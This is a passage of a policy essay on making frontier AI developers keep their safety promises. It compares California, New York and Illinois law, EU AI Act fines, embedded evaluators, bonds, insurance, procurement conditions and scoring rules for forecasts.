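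The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds and the security of model weights, but the company decides what to promise about each. It can also make promises outside the framework. OpenAI announced its pledge of computing power in a blog post, and Anthropic keeps its dated goals in a separate Roadmap. Breaking promises like these would not in itself violate the law unless the company had also written them into its framework.

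California also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a company manages that risk, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, which brings this rule closer than any other part of California's law to penalising optimism bias. A company could still be liable for promising a date it honestly believed in if no competent engineer would have accepted that date.

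However, the rule fits claims about the present better than promises. A company that says it has secured its model weights when it hasn't has made a false statement, but one that promises to secure them by June and fails may simply have been wrong. A court would probably want evidence that the company never meant to keep the promise, or had no good reason to expect success, before calling it misleading.

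A company can also avoid breaking its framework by changing it. The law lets it do this without anyone's permission, even if the change weakens the framework. When Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, it published its reasons, so the law would have allowed the withdrawal even if the pledge had been in its legal framework. Changing the framework presumably doesn't excuse an earlier breach. The law could apply to a case like the Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputes, but only if the Attorney General takes it up.

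The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses most of California's wording but requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, which makes a vague framework somewhat riskier. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

Illinois also requires audits, which the other two states do not, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From January 1, 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has followed its framework and the law's other transparency rules. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may read unredacted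 documents, but the developer can restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

These audits should make it harder to hide a breach. But the auditor checks only whether a company kept its promises, not whether the promises were good. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, who may be lenient in order to be rehired.

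### Small fines in America, larger ones in Europe

The state fines are far too small to deter the $50 million promise in the example. If half of all breaches are punished, a fine below $100 million wouldn't deter even a developer that is certain to fail. A $1 million fine would stop the developer with a 40 per cent chance of keeping its promise only from making promises worth less than $300,000 to it. Legislators had considered higher fines. An earlier version of California's bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York's original fines were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Those fines would have deterred more of the smaller promises, but not the $50 million one.

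Model Republic argues that a $1 million fine does little to deter a company like OpenAI, which it reports was worth $730 billion. But a lawsuit could hurt more than the fine because it might make internal documents and testimony public, as Musk's case against OpenAI did.

California also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of the most serious incidents when they report violations to the Attorney General. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. An employee who knew that a published safety deadline was impossible to meet could therefore provide evidence of what people inside the company privately believed, which outsiders rarely get.

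The EU's fines are much larger, but they aren't designed to punish broken promises. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can also fine a company that gives it misleading information or refuses it access to a model for an evaluation. Because negligence is enough, a company that was honestly optimistic but careless has no automatic defence. Article 101 does not list misleading statements to recruits or journalists as grounds for a fine.

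The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million. Even if the Commission somehow imposed that fine for half of all broken promises, it would deter only developers that gave themselves less than about an 83 per cent chance of keeping the $50 million promise. A developer that put its chance at 95 per cent would still make the promise.

Safety promises enter European law mainly through a voluntary code. Companies that sign the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) commit to writing a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, following it, updating it and notifying the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises frontier AI models. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, and takes their commitments into account when it sets a fine. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can withdraw its signature at any time,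 but it must then show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act and may have to answer more requests for information.

A company that leaves the code is therefore still bound by the law, whereas in the American states a company with a weaker framework has a lighter legal duty. But signatories of the code also choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, which narrows the difference.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

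A regulator can't punish a breach it never hears about. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access inside a developer, could make breaches easier to detect. They could also learn what staff really thought of a deadline.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced it had given six METR staff this kind of access and compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

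OpenAI described the terms of its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organisation works within an agreed scope, so an assessor studying one danger may not see how the company is handling another. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

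The most useful evidence of overpromising, such as an internal schedule that contradicts a public date, is also likely to be confidential, so a company may redact it. Under the state laws, a company that removes something from a document it must publish has to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. If evaluators' reports followed the same rule, a court could later find out what the company had removed.

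None of the three state laws requires a company to keep embedded evaluators. A company could promise them in its legal framework, but it could later rewrite that framework. Both arrangements are voluntary, so each company can presumably end its own after giving any notice it agreed to. The comparison with banks fails here because bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't send them away. An evaluator that hopes to stay has a reason to be tactful, much like officials who inflate the ratings of contractors they must keep working with. METR's position is somewhat stronger because it works inside both companies. Amodei wants a law requiring embedded evaluators, which would take the decision away from developers.

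### Bonds and compulsory insurance

The deterrent effect of a fine depends on how likely the developer thinks it is to fail, while the price of a guarantee depends on how likely the guarantor thinks that is. Guarantees are therefore better suited to deterring optimistic developers. Suppose the developer in the example had to find a guarantor who would pay $90 million if the developer failed to keep its promise. If the guarantor puts the chance of failure at 60 per cent, it needs a premium of at least $54 million, which is more than the promise is worth. The developer then has no reason to make the promise, even if it is 95 per cent sure of success. A fine would have to exceed $2 billion to deter the same developer.

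This works only if the guarantor bears at least part of the loss. Construction sureties can usually recover what they pay from the contractor. Under the same arrangement, a developer rich enough to repay its guarantor would in effect face an ordinary fine. But if the guarantor bears the whole loss, the developer has less reason to deliver once it has paid the premium, so the two should share it. Developers would also look for the cheapest guarantor, which would tend to be the one that most underestimated the risk, so the winner's curse would then fall on the guarantors.

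A bond also needs a result that somebody can check. It could cover a goal like Anthropic's automated red-teaming, but not a promise to keep risk acceptably low. Williams and Freund suggested a minimum safety budget for Anthropic. They did not propose backing it with a bond, but it would suit one because an accountant could check it.

Compulsory insurance would cover harm caused by a model rather than a developer's broken safety promise. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes it for frontier developers, following the example of nuclear power. The proposal aims to address companies' inability to pay for a catastrophe they caused and to reduce the winner's curse. An insurer would have good reason to inspect a developer's safeguards before setting a premium, whatever the developer had promised. However, a company can break a promise for years without having an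 accident, and the worst accidents could cost more than any insurer can pay.

### Conditions set by government buyers

A government that buys AI models can write a safety promise into its contract with the developer. Neither side can normally change a contract alone, so this would close the loophole in the state laws. The buyer could also hold back part of the price until the developer delivered a safeguard, much as Acea's inspectors could stop payments until a contractor fixed a serious violation. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so these contracts could make safety weaker as well as stronger, since a federal buyer might ask for fewer safeguards.

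US federal buyers already consider how contractors performed on earlier work, and they could count safety promises too. But scoring developers on the share of promises they kept would reward easy promises. A developer that made ten demanding promises and kept seven would score 70 per cent, while one that made two trivial promises and kept both would score 100. Acea avoided this problem by inspecting its contractors' worksites instead of checking whether they had kept their promises. An AI buyer could similarly run its own tests and score how well a model's safeguards held up.

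The small number of suppliers is a harder problem. Acea could choose among many contractors, but only a few companies make frontier models. The developers know that if a government excluded one of them, it might have to accept a worse product or pay more.

### Independent forecasts of safety goals

Daniel Kahneman argued that an independent body should check the forecasts for public projects, and his argument also applies to safety goals. Before a developer announced a deadline for a goal, outside forecasters would estimate the chance of meeting it, and the developer would publish their estimate beside its own.

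Public forecasts could help with honest optimism, which fines mostly fail to deter. A developer that believes it has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a safety promise might reconsider if forecasters with a good record put the chance at 40 per cent. If it doesn't, recruits and customers can give the promise less weight. If that cut the promise's value to the developer from $50 million to $20 million, the fine needed to deter the developer would fall from $2 billion to $800 million.

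Forecasts could also strengthen the ban on misleading statements. A company that had ignored a published estimate that it had a 40 per cent chance of meeting a safety goal would find it harder to persuade a court that its own confidence was reasonable. The forecasters might be too pessimistic, like the observers in the student experiments, and they still have very few finished safety goals to learn from. They would also need to know how the work was going, which embedded evaluators could tell them if the evaluators' agreements allowed it.

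### Would companies promise less?

The main objection to penalties is that a company can avoid them by promising less or using vaguer words. The best evidence for this is Anthropic's response to SB 53, a law it had endorsed. Anthropic could have complied using its existing detailed safety policy, but just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead. Model Republic describes the framework as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the policy, without legal force. Model Republic argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow.

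This evidence covers only one company and comes from one of its critics. A document written to comply with a statute may be shorter simply because it covers only what the statute requires. The fine can't be the whole explanation, since $1 million is trivial to Anthropic, but lawyers tend to avoid unnecessary commitments in any document a court may read. Anthropic's later withdrawal of its pledge to pause is weaker evidence, because the company gave other reasons for it. Anthropic also declined to set a new dated goal on data retention when no fine was at stake, so companies have other reasons to promise less.

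Giving up a promise can do harm. A company that no longer names a date may work more slowly, since students usually met deadlines set by others even when they missed their own predictions. But some promises are better not made, as Williams and Freund concluded about Anthropic's pledge to pause. More modest promises can also accompany better results. At Acea, contractors stopped making suspiciously low offers and their work became safer.

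A law can also impose duties that don't depend on what a company promises. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a threshold of computing power for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. A blocked release would usually cost a company far more than $1 million. But Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make such decisions well. He also writes that in 2023 and 2024 there was a high risk of passing laws that demanded pointless work and missed the real dangers.

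Somebody would still have to write the standards. According to Model Republic, Dean Ball thinks SB 53's lack of detail is arguably a strength, because AI changes too fast for officials to choose the best standards. Model Republic agrees that officials shouldn't write them but objects to leaving the job to the companies. It cites financial accounting, where an independent board writes the rules under a federal regulator's supervision. Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark have proposed that governments set the goals for AI and license competing private bodies to develop the technical methods. If developers could choose among these bodies, they might pick the most lenient, so the government would have to supervise the bodies closely.

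Another answer to the objection is to reward companies for publishing promises. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This would encourage publication, but it would also leave developers with less to lose from an accident, and in auction theory, bidders with little to lose make the most reckless bids.

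A better-targeted penalty would fall on overconfidence instead of failure. Suppose a developer had to state its chance of reaching each goal and pay $10 million times the square of its error. If it claimed a 95 per cent chance, its error would be 0.95 if it missed the goal and 0.05 if it met it. A developer that privately believed it had a 40 per cent chance would expect to pay $2.4 million if it admitted this and $5.4 million if it claimed 95 per cent. Honesty would minimise its expected payment, and it could still announce an ambitious goal. Developers that sincerely overestimated their chances would pay too, and might make more accurate estimates after a few goals.

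The extra $3 million would deter exaggeration only if sounding confident were worth less than that to the developer, so important promises would need a much larger multiplier. The rule would also work only for goals with a clear yes-or-no result. Developers could still choose easy goals, as Anthropic has sometimes done in its Roadmap.
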